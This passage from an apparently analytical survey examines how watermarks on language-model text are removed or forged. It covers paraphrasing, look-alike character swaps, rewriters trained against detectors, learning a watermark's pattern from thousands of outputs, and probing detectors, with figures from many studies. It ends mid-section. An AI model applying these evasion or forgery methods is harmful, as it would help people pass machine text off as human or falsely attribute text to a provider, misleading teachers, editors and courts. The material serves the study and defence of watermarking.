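The argument also has limited scope, because an attacker rarely has to replace every word. In the football answer, the attack raised the probability that unmarked text would score as high by chance from about two in a quadrillion to 9%, even though it left one 13-word sentence unchanged.

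Who does the rewriting also matters. If a second language model replaces every word, the text is still AI-generated. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained classifiers to identify whether a text came from a person or from one of six language models, then had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts. The best classifier's score fell by 57% when the original author counted as the right answer, but by only 7% when ChatGPT did. Anthropic's argument therefore works only when a person does the rewriting.

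Whether removing a watermark counts as a successful attack also depends on what made the text valuable. Harel-Canada and colleagues reproduce an essay on space exploration that a language model had reworded in 108 steps, one sentence at a time. Almost every sentence is different, yet the essay still moves from satellite communication and medical imaging to climate monitoring, scarce resources, and finally NASA's Artemis programme and helium-3 on the Moon. Suppose a student had done that rewording by hand. The sentences would be the student's, but the argument, its order and its examples would have come from the model. A teacher grading the argument would have good reason to call this AI work, and to call the missing watermark a successful removal. Similarly, Tripto and colleagues propose that paraphrasing should leave authorship unchanged where content matters most, as in a scientific article,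 and change it where style matters most, as in telling human prose from machine prose.

The rewritten essay might still fail a strict test of whether it preserves the original's meaning. The original said that NASA aimed to return people to the Moon by 2024 and to establish a lasting presence there in the long term. The rewrite says that NASA aimed to establish a self-sustaining community there by 2024.

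A poem's value, by contrast, lies in its wording. If someone asks Claude for a sonnet about the sea and then replaces every word, the result is a different sonnet about the sea. Anthropic's argument is strongest here, since little of Claude's work is left except the subject. The rewriter has also lost the poem they wanted to pass off as their own, so the only sensible way to judge an attack on a poem is by how much of the wording survives.

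In a poem, the choice between "overcast" and "grey" affects sound and rhythm, though Anthropic gives it as an example of the "low-stakes choices" its watermark uses. 404 Media objected to that description on behalf of writers. But if every word matters, an attacker can't change many of them without spoiling the poem, and so can't weaken the mark much. This protection requires a text long enough to carry a detectable mark. A ten-word slogan is too short, so someone can copy it unchanged without being detected.

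## Attackers who can only rewrite the text

A no-box attacker has only a single watermarked text and a program that rewords it, and can't see which words carry the watermark or check whether it is gone. The attacker can only change much of the text and hope the detector misses what is left of the watermark. How much has to change depends on the context length h and the length of the text.

### Why rewriting weakens the signal

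Because the seed at each position comes from the h tokens before it, a position keeps its score only if its own token and those h tokens all survive the rewriting. If the rewriter changes a share e of the tokens at random, each token survives with probability 1 − e, so the share of the signal that remains is about

(1 − e)^(h+1).

The other positions score at chance level. In a green-list text with γ = 0.25, a quarter of them are still green on average, but they add nothing to the surplus that the detector measures.

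Suppose the rewriter changes one token in five. With a context of h = 1 token, 0.8² = 0.64 of the signal remains. With h = 3, 0.8⁴ = 0.41 remains, and with h = 4, the published setting of SynthID-Text, 0.33 remains. Unigram, whose green list never changes, has h = 0 and retains 0.8. Designers still use longer contexts because shorter ones make it easier for an attacker to learn the pattern from the model's outputs.

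A longer text can lose more of its signal and still be detected. The earlier example text, with 45% green tokens, scores z = 6.5 at 200 tokens and falls below the threshold of 4 when less than about 61% of the signal remains. At 800 tokens, it scores 13 and falls below the threshold when less than about 31% remains. With h = 1, a rewriter has to change about 22% of the tokens in the short text to reach that point, and about 45% in the long one. With h = 4, the figures are 9% and 21%. These are averages, and a text right at the threshold has an even chance of escaping detection.

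Real edits also cluster, which helps the detector. If someone replaces one 40-token paragraph of a 200-token text, then with h = 4 the detector loses those 40 positions and the next four, and 78% of the signal remains. If they instead change 40 tokens scattered through the text, only 33% remains. Moving a sentence removes little of the signal, since only the first few tokens after each join have a new context. People who adjust a word or two in every line are therefore the most likely to remove a token-based watermark by accident.

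### Paraphrase, translation and repeated rewriting

A thorough paraphrase changes so many words that few runs of h + 1 tokens survive, so the first paraphrase should remove most of the watermark signal. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured this over up to five successive rewrites. It used 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, with a green-list watermark adapted to that way of writing. Four other open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, then rewrote every text in five styles, without information about the watermark or feedback from the detector.

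The detector flagged 87.9% of the texts before rewriting and 14% to 41% after one rewrite, depending on the model and style. After five rewrites, it flagged an average in the low teens of percent. The average share of green tokens, which should be 25% in unmarked text, shows where the loss occurred.

| Number of rewrites | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | 37.4% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
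| Signal remaining | 100% | 26% | 20% | 15% | 14% | 14% |

The first rewrite removed about three-quarters of the signal, and the next four together removed only about half of what was left. Ameen and colleagues call repeated rewriting a much stronger attack than a single rewrite, but this is true mainly of texts that were still just above the detection threshold after the first pass.

The remaining signal could still be detectable in a long document. If the text with 45% green tokens lost signal at the same rate, it would need about 1,100 tokens to reach z = 4 after one rewrite and nearly 4,000 after five. A student's essay might be 1,100 tokens long, but few product reviews would be. The remaining signal may also be partly an artefact, because *Chainwash* does not compare its results with unwatermarked texts rewritten in the same way, which might also contain slightly more than 25% green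 tokens.

The most quoted result in *Chainwash* is that detection fell to 4.86% with the most successful combinations of model and style. The detector's threshold was loose enough to flag about 5% of unmarked text, so at 4.86% it was doing no better than chance. With the least successful combination, in which one of the models made the text more conversational, the detector still flagged about a third of the texts after five rounds. Ameen and colleagues used no human readers to judge quality, only a single automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which averaged above 0.92 after one rewrite and about 0.86 after five.

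*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports much lower removal rates, at most 23% for Unigram and 14% for SynthID-Text. It tested nine attacks on 100 watermarked texts per scheme, including word swaps, two paraphrasing models, and translation into French, German or Spanish and back. The rates are lower largely because of how the paper counts successes. An attack on a Unigram text succeeded only if the text's score fell below z = 0, which is roughly the average for text that never had a watermark. A third or more of unwatermarked texts would also score too high to meet that standard.

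The more effective paraphrasing model cut the average Unigram score from 8.43 to 0.93, and the highest-scoring rewrite scored 3.54. A detector with a threshold of 4 would therefore have missed all 100 texts, rather than the 23 that *Vaporizer* reports. The paraphrases also contained almost no grammatical errors, whereas replacing words with synonyms raised the average number of errors per text from about 3 to 31 and left most of the watermark signal in place.

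Translation did less damage. After a round trip through another language, the Unigram texts kept 73–78% of their margin over unmarked text, while the SynthID-Text outputs kept 40–47%. The survival formula predicts a gap in that direction, since Unigram ignores context and SynthID-Text normally depends on the four preceding tokens. If translation had changed 24% of the tokens at random, a scheme with h = 4 would have kept only about a quarter of its signal. SynthID-Text kept more, which is consistent with clustered changes, since translation leaves some phrases intact.

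Ng and colleagues also tested a scheme that hides a digital signature in the text, so that anyone can verify it without a secret key. Every attack, even simple word swaps, removed the signature from every text, because a signature fails verification if any part of it is damaged. *VOW* (2026) found that the same scheme failed under synonym replacement and paraphrasing. *VOW* also proposes its own watermark that outsiders can check, but its detection rate was below 10% after paraphrasing by either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, so the attacker did not need a strong model.

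Some watermarks survive repeated paraphrasing better than others. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to follow watermarking instructions in its prompt. After three successive paraphrases, the detector scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one in 80–87% of pairs, down from more than 99% before the attack. This measure, called AUC, covers every threshold, so a high value does not guarantee that the detector catches many marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

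### Small changes to characters

An attacker can also disturb a watermark without rewording anything. A detector splits text into tokens before scoring them, and a single odd character can change the split. Replacing a letter in the middle of a word with a look-alike from another alphabet may turn one token into three. Zhang and colleagues (NDSS 2026) compare this with replacing the whole word. With h = 1, a new word spoils two positions, its own and the next. The altered letter spoils four, because the three fragments and the token after them all score at chance level.

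A character change does more damage than a word replacement because it dilutes the watermark. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a run of four marked tokens keeps two good positions after either change, but these are two out of four after a word replacement and two out of six after a character change.

Zhang and colleagues tested five watermarks on 100-token texts from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their first attacker has no access to the detector and alters characters at random places. Changing one token in ten this way removed the green-list, Unigram or SynthID-Text watermark from an average of 17% of texts, compared with 7% when the attacker replaced the same number of words with synonyms. The same character changes removed the other two watermarks, which are designed to preserve the model's probabilities, from 66–82% of texts. Altering half the tokens removed each of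 the five watermarks from at least 83% of texts.

The other attacker can submit a limited number of versions of each text to the detector and receives a score for each. Zhang and colleagues used such scores to train an imitation of the detector, then had a search program test its guesses on the imitation. With the same limit of one token in ten, the average success rate across the five schemes rose from 35% to 65% on OPT's texts and from 43% to 66% on LLaMA's. For SynthID-Text, it rose from 14% to 42% on OPT's texts and from 18% to 36% on LLaMA's.

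The limit in "limited access" applies to each text, but training the imitation took between 5,000 and 50,000 queries in total. A provider that counts queries per account would notice that many. A provider that returns only a yes or no would withhold the scores that Zhang and colleagues used to train their imitation.

Readers tolerated the character changes fairly well. Fifteen people each rated 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.63 for the marked originals, 2.48 for paraphrases, 2.24 for texts with altered characters and 1.26 for texts with synonym replacements. But unlike paraphrasing, altering characters leaves obvious traces. Software can easily spot a file full of foreign look-alike letters, and a teacher who found them in an essay would have evidence of tampering even if the watermark were gone.

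A detector can also clean up the text before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues tried four clean-up steps: correcting spelling, converting characters to a standard form, deleting strange ones, and reading the text back from an image. The attack still succeeded against 63–70% of texts on average. But in every test, the attacker had prepared for the clean-up step in use. None of these steps is enough on its own against someone who expects it. The tests didn't measure how well cleaning works against people who apply a trick they have read about, who are probably more common.

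### SynthID-Text under rewriting

Outside tests of SynthID-Text, the method behind both Gemini's and Claude's watermarks, have used the open-source code on open models. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used SynthID-Text as a baseline for a new watermark, with every detector set to a 1% false positive rate. The SynthID-Text detector caught 99.8% of unaltered watermarked book summaries by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It caught 23.8% after GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased them, and 10.4% when the paraphraser also had to avoid the original's wording.

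The green-list method did better on the same summaries, at 64.0% and 34.4%. One reason may be its shorter context, since by the survival formula each changed word then removes less of the watermark. The method also biases the model's word choices more strongly, which affects the writing. In all four settings that Huo and colleagues tested, an AI judge ranked SynthID-Text output above unmarked text and green-list text below it.

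*Vaporizer* has similar results if we ignore its strict criterion for removal. Its unmarked texts had an average SynthID-Text score of 0.501 (standard deviation 0.009). If those scores are roughly normal, a threshold of about 0.522 gives 1% false positives. Marked texts averaged 0.563, texts with synonym replacements 0.510, and translated texts 0.526 to 0.530. A detector with that threshold would miss about nine in ten of the synonym texts and a third of the translated ones. Under the strict criterion, Ng and colleagues counted the watermark as removed from 11% and 2–3% of them, respectively. However, the synonym texts were hardly usable, with more than ten times as many grammatical errors as the originals.

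*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), which examines whether watermark evidence could stand up in court, reports the harshest result. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model paraphrased SynthID-Text outputs, the detector missed 58 of the 59 rewrites of texts it had originally detected. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector had recognised only 6 of the 30 original texts. All 59 rewrites therefore come from six texts, which were probably close to the detection limit themselves, given that the detector missed the other 24. The setup also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, a false positive rate of 5.4%. A better-calibrated detector would probably have recognised more of the originals and might still have detected some of them after paraphrasing.

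Tamim and Khan also cite a larger benchmark, *WaterPark* (2025), in which moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%. One pass through ChatGPT brought the rate below 30% for all ten watermarks tested. In *MarkSec*, plain rewriting was the attack that most often removed the mark while keeping the text acceptable. Across these studies, ordinary paraphrase usually defeats SynthID-Text at the lengths researchers tend to use, which are a few hundred tokens. The success rates differ because a light paraphrase leaves more of the text in place than a heavy one and because each study set its detection threshold differently.

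### Watermarks placed in the meaning

If rewording destroys a pattern in the words, a designer can try putting the pattern in the meaning of the sentences instead. An encoder program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that act as coordinates, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The provider uses a secret key to divide this space into regions and marks some of them as valid. The model redrafts each sentence until it falls in a valid region, and the detector counts the sentences in valid regions. A paraphrase usually moves a sentence only a short distance, so the sentence tends to stay in its region.

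SemStamp, an early scheme of this kind, uses each sentence's region to determine which regions are valid for the next. It resists a paraphraser that works one sentence at a time. But someone who rewrites the whole text may reorder, join or split sentences. If a different sentence now comes before a given one, that sentence is checked against a different set of valid regions and passes only by chance, even if its wording is unchanged. Token-based schemes are weak against word changes but lose little when sentences are reordered.

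Huo and colleagues designed SAMark so that detection does not depend on the order of the sentences. The key fixes two directions in the space of meanings. For each response, the software chooses a side of each direction at random and keeps every sentence on that side. The detector does not know which sides were chosen, so for each direction it finds the side that most of the sentences are on and measures how strongly they lean that way.

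Huo and colleagues tested it on two models and two kinds of text, with GPT-4.1-mini as the rewriter. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four results, measured as the share of watermarked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Untouched | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, avoiding the original wording | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
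| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |
| SemStamp | 95–97% | 29–50% | 17–40% | 55–64% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 82–88% |

SAMark lost much less than the other methods when the rewriter worked harder. Its main drawback is the extra computation. It drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, generating about 47 tokens for every token the reader sees, compared with one for SynthID-Text. Its effect on quality is less clear. In direct comparisons on web text from the Mistral model, the AI judge preferred SAMark's output to unmarked text 82% of the time. When the same judge ranked all the methods together on the same material, it placed SAMark slightly below unmarked text, as it did in three of the four settings.

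None of the rewriters in that study knew about the watermark. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tested an attacker who knows about it and has the marked text, a 3-billion-parameter model and a public encoder, but not the provider's encoder or key. The attack tries to move each sentence as far as possible in semantic space. Because it rewrites the text as a whole, it can also reorder, split and join sentences.

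When it had to keep at least 90% of the content and the detector had a 5% false positive rate, the attack succeeded on 33% of texts marked with SAMark, 33% with k-SemStamp (a variant of SemStamp), 46% with PMark and 48% with SemStamp. These rates include the marked texts that the detector would have missed without an attack, about 14% for SAMark.

The same tests found that SAMark often misses watermarks even in text that no one has altered. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 46% of unaltered watermarked texts, whereas Huo and colleagues had found 94–99%. The detector bases its test on the text it is examining, so any passage that sticks closely to one topic will score highly, with or without a watermark. When Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum calibrated it on human-written news text, they had to set a very high threshold to limit false positives. The two studies used different models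 and texts, so the true detection rate for a given use could be anywhere between their figures.

Their own design, SwordStamp, published in August 2026, changes SemStamp in three main ways. It drafts 64 candidates and picks the one deepest inside a valid region, so a rewrite has to move it further to leave the region. It keeps the same valid regions for the whole text, so order doesn't matter. It also watermarks fragments of at most 15 words, cut where the meaning shifts, so splitting or joining sentences does less damage.

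The better of its two versions, k-SwordStamp, limited an attacker who knew the new design and had adapted to it to 11% success, compared with 33% for k-SemStamp. A general-purpose paraphraser succeeded on only 4.5% of the texts. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector still caught 97% of unaltered watermarked texts. At a 1% rate, it caught 94%, and the adaptive attacker's success rate was 21%.

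Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum gave the attacker the key as a stress test. With the largest search, 85% of the rewrites escaped detection, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content, so the success rate was 40%, compared with 66% for k-SemStamp. Even an attacker who can see exactly which fragments trigger the detector has to find other ways to express the same content, whereas a synonym is often enough against token-based schemes.

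SwordStamp needs more computation than SemStamp, and its text reads slightly worse. k-SwordStamp drafts about 107 candidates per sentence and scored 76.2% for quality with a language-model judge, compared with 5 candidates and 80.6% for k-SemStamp. SwordStamp's fixed valid regions also create a pattern that an attacker with many watermarked texts could learn. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum acknowledge this but argue that the pattern would help less than in a token-based scheme, because the attacker would still need to find a faithful rewrite that falls outside those regions.

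Meaning-based watermarks also need a fair amount of text. If a quarter of the regions are valid, a 12-sentence text with every sentence in a valid region scores z = 6. Rewriting that moves four of those sentences out lowers the score to 3.3, below a threshold of 4. Shorter units give the detector more to count. The small number of sentences in a typical answer probably explains why researchers in this area often report results at 5% false positives, a rate too high for a university to use to accuse students.

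The attackers in these tests were also limited. The test of SwordStamp used a paraphraser with 3 billion parameters, and far stronger models are now free for anyone to use. Huo and colleagues used a stronger rewriter, but it was not aimed at the watermark. A capable model that also targets the watermark might do better than either. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tested only English news text of up to 256 tokens from one 8-billion-parameter model, and used language models to judge quality throughout.

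### From small open models to deployed systems

None of these experiments ran a provider's own detector on text from that provider's products. Researchers used open models with 1.3 to 24 billion parameters, mostly with default settings, and wrote or borrowed the detection code. Google and Anthropic may use different settings, and a provider can train its scoring function on far more data than an academic group has. Tamim and Khan's detector missed 80% of unmodified SynthID-Text outputs, so it is a poor substitute for Google's.

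Tests on small models may instead overstate how much rewriting a watermark can withstand. Dathathri and colleagues noted that larger models tend to leave less room for a watermark, so a scheme tested on OPT, a small model from 2022, may start with a stronger signal than it would have in a current product. The exact percentages in these studies should therefore not be applied to Gemini or Claude, where they could be too high or too low.

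The mechanism carries over to larger models, since the survival formula has no term for model size. The attack is also realistic, because the experiment used rewriting models that people actually use. A student who pastes an essay written by Claude into another chatbot is doing roughly what GPT-4.1-mini did to Mistral's text. Any scheme that computes its seeds from the preceding words will lose most of its signal when someone replaces most of those words.

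Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector dropped from 80% to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, which supports this. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the text has lost well over half of its signal. By the formula, that implies a context of at least two tokens or edits that were better targeted than random word changes. Milis and colleagues found removal rates of 70–95% for whole-text rephrasing on open models, which also supports this.

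The test results for meaning-based schemes are harder to generalize. These schemes' advantage depends on an encoder that groups paraphrases together and a provider willing to generate dozens of candidates for each sentence. A scheme that generates 47 times as many tokens would be very expensive for a service with Gemini's traffic. A service with few users and a strong need for traceable text, such as a publisher's in-house writing tool, could afford it more easily.

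## Attackers who know the scheme or learn it from the model's outputs

An attacker who can only rewrite text can do better by studying the published algorithm, which is free and requires no contact with the provider. They can also collect thousands of the model's outputs and learn part of the watermark's pattern from them. Knowing the algorithm mainly helps them remove the watermark, but knowing part of the pattern also lets them forge it.

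### Practising on a copy of the scheme

An attacker who knows the watermarking algorithm can run it with their own keys. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained a rewriting model this way. They had an open model write watermarked texts under random keys, had the rewriting model reword each text several times, and used their own copy of the detector to find which versions escaped detection. They then trained the rewriting model to favour versions that escaped and still read well. Because the keys kept changing, the model could not learn which words any one key favours, so it had to learn to reword text in ways that remove the mark under most keys.

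The researchers tested four watermarks that act on individual tokens, including the green-list method and Gumbel-max, at a false positive rate of 1%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to rewrite text evaded detection on at least 96.6% of texts from a 13-billion-parameter model when it had been trained against the same watermark, and on at least 94.3% when it had been trained against a different one.

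This transfer suggests that the details of each scheme mattered little. On Gumbel-max text from a 70-billion-parameter model, the untrained rewriter evaded detection 61.8% of the time. Rewriters trained on other schemes evaded it 90.9% to 97.6% of the time, and one trained on Gumbel-max itself did so 97.3% of the time. Training seems to have taught the models to reword more thoroughly, since a trained rewriter shared fewer word sequences with the original than GPT-4o did. A provider would gain little by keeping its method secret, because an attacker could train on any published scheme of the same type. None of the four watermarks is based on the meaning of sentences, so the result may not extend to schemes that are.

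In one example, half the vocabulary was on the green list, and a passage about *Don Quixote* had 163 green tokens out of 199 (z = 9.0). The untrained model's paraphrase had 125 out of 194 (z = 4.0), so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would still have flagged it. The trained model's paraphrase had 81 out of 159 (z = 0.2). A language model produced the main quality score by grading each rewrite as an answer to the original prompt, so a rewrite could lose some of the original's content and still score well.

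### What a large sample gives away

Stealing is possible because a watermark with a fixed key favours the same tokens each time a context recurs. In the earlier weather example, the green list raised the probability of "grey" from 40% to 83%. Over 20 such choices, an attacker would see "grey" about 17 times, compared with 8 in ordinary text, a gap of nearly four standard deviations. Rarer words take more samples to learn. If green tokens normally hold a quarter of the probability, a green word that normally appears 1% of the time would appear 2.8% of the time with the watermark, or about 14 times instead of 5 in 500 occurrences of the context.

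The attacker gets an incomplete and partly wrong list of the tokens that the watermark probably favours after common contexts, but never learns the key. The list can still be enough to remove the watermark by avoiding those tokens when rewriting text, or to forge it by choosing them.

### The 2024 attack

Jovanović and colleagues were the first to automate stealing and to test it on watermarks that researchers had considered safe. Their main target was a green-list variant that others had recommended as the best compromise between quality and robustness. The attacker knew the scheme and its settings but saw only complete answers, and had no access to the detector or to unwatermarked output from the provider's model. The researchers collected 30,000 answers for $42, although the attack's results levelled off after about 10,000 answers.

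The attacker learned the watermark's pattern from continuations of news articles, and the attack also worked on creative writing and book reports. The attacker used a different model to estimate how often each word appears in ordinary text. Using the provider's own unwatermarked text instead made no notable difference.

The researchers tested removal on long texts, averaging more than 1,000 tokens, which earlier work had found hard to strip of watermarks, and set the false positive rate at one in a thousand. A paraphrasing model alone removed the watermark from at most 3% of texts, and from at most 32% after five rounds. When steered away from the tokens the attacker thought were green, the same model removed it from 76% to 90% of texts. One story had a z-score of 29.9 as first generated, 6.9 after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.8 after a steered one.

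Steering can also leave too few green tokens. On a green-list scheme that uses only the previous token, at least half of the steered paraphrases had fewer green tokens than at least 95% of ordinary texts would. A detector that also flagged improbably low scores might catch some of these, though an attacker who expected this could steer less.

The effect on forgery, which is impossible by rewriting alone, was even larger. An open model that favoured the stolen tokens answered prompts of the attacker's choosing. The detector identified more than 80% of the answers as watermarked, with GPT-4 also judging them well written. The method worked equally well on harmful requests that the provider's model refused, so a provider's watermark could appear on text that its model would not have written.

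These figures come from a strong watermark with δ = 4, which multiplies the weight of a green token by 55, compared with 7.4 at the more common δ = 2. A stronger watermark is easier to detect and to learn.

### What later attacks no longer needed

Later researchers dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the scheme's settings. Huang, Pu and Wan (2024), in *B^4*, assume an attacker who knows only that some watermark exists. The attacker trains a small model to imitate the watermarked outputs, then uses a paraphraser that avoids what the small model tends to produce. The attacker never has to describe the watermark's pattern, so the method is not limited to green-list watermarks.

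In tests on three models and four watermarks, at fixed levels of similarity to the original, this attack left a weaker signal than each of three ordinary rewriting methods in 23 of 24 comparisons. It did best against Unigram, whose fixed green list is the easiest to learn. On a 72-billion-parameter model, with a fairly loose similarity requirement, the detector scored a rewritten Unigram text above an unmarked one in only 27% of pairs, compared with 65–84% for the other methods. Gumbel-max was the hardest to remove, at 71% of pairs for this attack and 86–91% for the others. When the rewrite had to stay very close to the original, every method did poorly.

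The attacker knew less about the scheme and so had to collect more text. The attack used 200,000 outputs, which cost about $90, though 100,000 were also enough. When Li and colleagues accounted for text quality, this was the only attack built on stolen information that ever beat the best ordinary rewriting.

*De-mark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attacks green lists by asking the model to choose between words it should pick equally often. With δ = 2, the watermark turns a 50/50 choice between a green and a red word into 88/12, a bias that shows up after a few answers. The attacker can then estimate the context length and the strength of the watermark, and identify green tokens with about 86% accuracy. A second model using this information produced text that the detector accepted as watermarked in 79–94% of cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

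Their removal method needs more access because it uses the provider's token probabilities to undo the watermark's bias while the model is writing. It cut detection from 82–95% to 2–15% with almost no loss of quality. It can't remove the watermark from finished text, and it fails if the provider doesn't disclose probabilities. In a test on ChatGPT, where the researchers had added the watermark themselves, detection fell from 90% to 25%.

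*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested stealing on both green-list watermarks and SynthID-Text. The attacker had 10,000 outputs, did not know the watermark's settings and could not query the detector. At each word, the attack chose among several guesses about which preceding tokens the watermark depends on. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 36–48% of forged green-list texts as watermarked, but 4–13% of forged SynthID-Text texts.

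Under the same conditions, the detector accepted 6–19% of the green-list forgeries made with the method of Jovanović and colleagues, compared with 80% in the original study. The smaller sample and shorter forgeries (200 tokens instead of about 450) probably explain much of the gap.

Removal also differed in this study, where an ordinary paraphrase alone cut detection of SynthID-Text from 100% to 7–19%, and using the stolen pattern reduced it further to 1–4%. Stolen information therefore seems to help removal most in long texts, where enough of the signal survives a paraphrase to be detected.

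### Short and long contexts

By the survival formula, a watermark with a short context withstands editing better, but it is also easier to learn because an attacker sees each context more often. The 30,000 answers in the 2024 attack contained at most 24 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a one-token context, each possible context would appear up to 480 times on average. With a four-token context, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible contexts. An attacker would see the common ones often enough to learn from them, but most others once or never.

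Jovanović and colleagues tested schemes across this range. The table shows the lowest and highest results from two models and two sets of prompts.

| What decides the green list, besides the key | Marks removed by paraphrase alone | Marks removed with the stolen pattern | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Unigram) | 1–11% | 66–94% | 79–85% |
| The previous token | 26–38% | 77–85% | 82–96% |
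| Mainly one token, picked from the last three and the candidate | 0–3% | 76–90% | 81–87% |
| All three preceding tokens | 71–92% | 96–98% | 54–77% |

The two schemes at the bottom both look back three tokens. One uses only the token with the smallest hash value, so a single surviving word can preserve the pattern. An attacker can learn this scheme almost as easily as one that looks back one token. The other mixes all three tokens into the seed, which makes it the hardest to forge and by far the easiest to remove. When the attacker used some other open models, the forgery success rate against this scheme fell as low as 22%.

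How hard a scheme is to learn therefore depends on how many tokens enter the seed, not how far back the scheme looks. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* supports this, since its attack did about equally well on schemes that used a single token one, two or three places back. The attack did much worse on a scheme that used a token four places back, but this is weak evidence of security because the attack examined only the three preceding tokens.

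Jovanović and colleagues concluded that resistance to forgery and resistance to removal do not really conflict, since the schemes that were easy to steal could be both forged and removed. This holds for an attacker with thousands of outputs. For a student with one essay, the relevant test is paraphrasing alone, and mixing more tokens into the seed makes the watermark much easier to remove that way. SynthID-Text uses four tokens, which favors protection against forgery. That suits a provider that worries more about false accusations than about missed texts.

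### Several keys, changing keys and rate limits

Using several keys gives the attacker less text to learn each pattern from, but weakens detection. If the software switches between two keys from one token to the next, the detector has to count a token as green when it is on either key's green list. With a quarter of the vocabulary on each list, 44% of tokens in ordinary text are then green by chance (1 − 0.75²). The 200-token example that scores z = 6.5 with one key would score only about 4.3.

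Choosing one key for each response weakens detection less. The detector has to try every key, so it needs a higher threshold. If the threshold is 4 with one key, it has to be about 4.5 with ten keys, and a text has to be about 27% longer for the detector to catch it. With 365 keys, the threshold has to be about 5.2 and the text about 70% longer.

Using a few keys gives little protection against forgery. When Jovanović and colleagues split 30,000 responses among three keys, 78–81% of forgeries still passed, and with four keys 68–73% did. They suggest that what the attacker learns about each key often concerns different contexts, so the patterns rarely conflict. A concurrent study they cite found that using many keys makes removal easier, because the combined outputs reveal the model's original word preferences.

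Replacing the key regularly would limit how much text an attacker could collect under each one. But a business can order 10,000 reviews in a day, so the key would have to change very often. Replacement also does little against forgery, because the detector must keep accepting old keys. An attacker who has learned last year's pattern can still forge text that passes under last year's key, unless the provider has reliable evidence of when the text was written.

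Limiting queries has the same difficulty. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* reports that its attack needed 2,000 outputs to match the 2024 method's results with 10,000. A limit low enough to stop this attack would also block many paying customers, and an attacker could get around it by using several accounts.

### Stealing from a commercial model in 2026

Price is unlikely to stop attackers, since 30,000 answers would cost $420 even at ten times the 2024 price. Terms of use that forbid reverse engineering help only if the provider can detect it. Thousands of prompts that force a choice between two words are easier to spot than requests to continue news articles, which look like ordinary use.

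Keeping the settings secret also offers little protection, because the later attacks either estimate them or work without them. Watermarking text in only some countries may help the attacker. If OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's answers in the EU but not elsewhere, an attacker can compare watermarked and unwatermarked text from the same model, although the 2024 tests suggest that the gain would be small.

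The lack of a public detector is a more serious obstacle. In the 2024 results in the table above, up to 34% of the steered paraphrases kept the watermark or lost too much of the meaning, and an attacker without the detector can't tell which ones kept it. That may worry a student handing in one essay, but it matters much less to a firm that posts thousands of reviews and only needs most of them to pass.

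None of these attacks targeted a watermark deployed by a company. For SynthID-Text, which Gemini and Claude use, the 2026 test suggests that a student gains almost nothing from stealing the watermark's pattern, because paraphrasing already removes most marks from short texts. Paraphrasing doesn't help a forger, who has to learn the pattern. The 4–13% success rate came from 10,000 outputs, and Huang and colleagues estimate that 200,000 would cost about $90.

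## Attackers who can query the detector

A watermark is useful as evidence only if someone other than the provider can check for it. A teacher, an editor or a court needs an answer from the detector, but the same answer helps anyone trying to remove the watermark. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons not to leave all checking to the provider. Someone who wants to know whether a summary of their medical record is machine-written may not want to send it to an AI company. And if a court must decide whether a company's model wrote a harmful text, the company should not be the only one able to run the test.

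Publishing the key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone write the watermark into any text. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that third parties could fill the web with text that carries a provider's mark. Keeping the key secret and publishing only the detector's answers is also risky. The Secure Digital Music Initiative, a project to protect recorded music, let outsiders query a detector like one inside a music player. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, such access has often been enough to evade even complex detectors.

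### What each kind of answer reveals

A yes-or-no detector lets an attacker try one rewrite after another and stop at the first one it doesn't flag. A detector that scores every token shows which words carry the watermark, so the attacker can change only those. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a "public mode" for the green-list method, in which everyone knows the key and can compute these scores.

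A score for the whole text is nearly as revealing, as the earlier example of adding one word showed. Milis and colleagues point out that comparing scores this way is slightly noisy in the middle of a text, because removing a word there also changes the seeds of the next h positions. It also takes many queries, about 18,000 for an attacker who tests 50 candidates for each token of a 360-token text.

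*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can use a detector's scores both to remove a watermark and to forge one. As a defence against forgery, it proposed adding noise to the score. The detector computes the noise from the submitted text, so the same text always gets the same noise and an attacker cannot average it away by repeating the query.

### How much access to the detector helps

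In October 2026, Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much each kind of detector response helps an attacker. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The answers averaged about 360 tokens, and the detector had a false positive rate of one in a thousand. They tested Gumbel-max and the green-list method, each with one key and with two. The two-key versions chose a key at random for each token.

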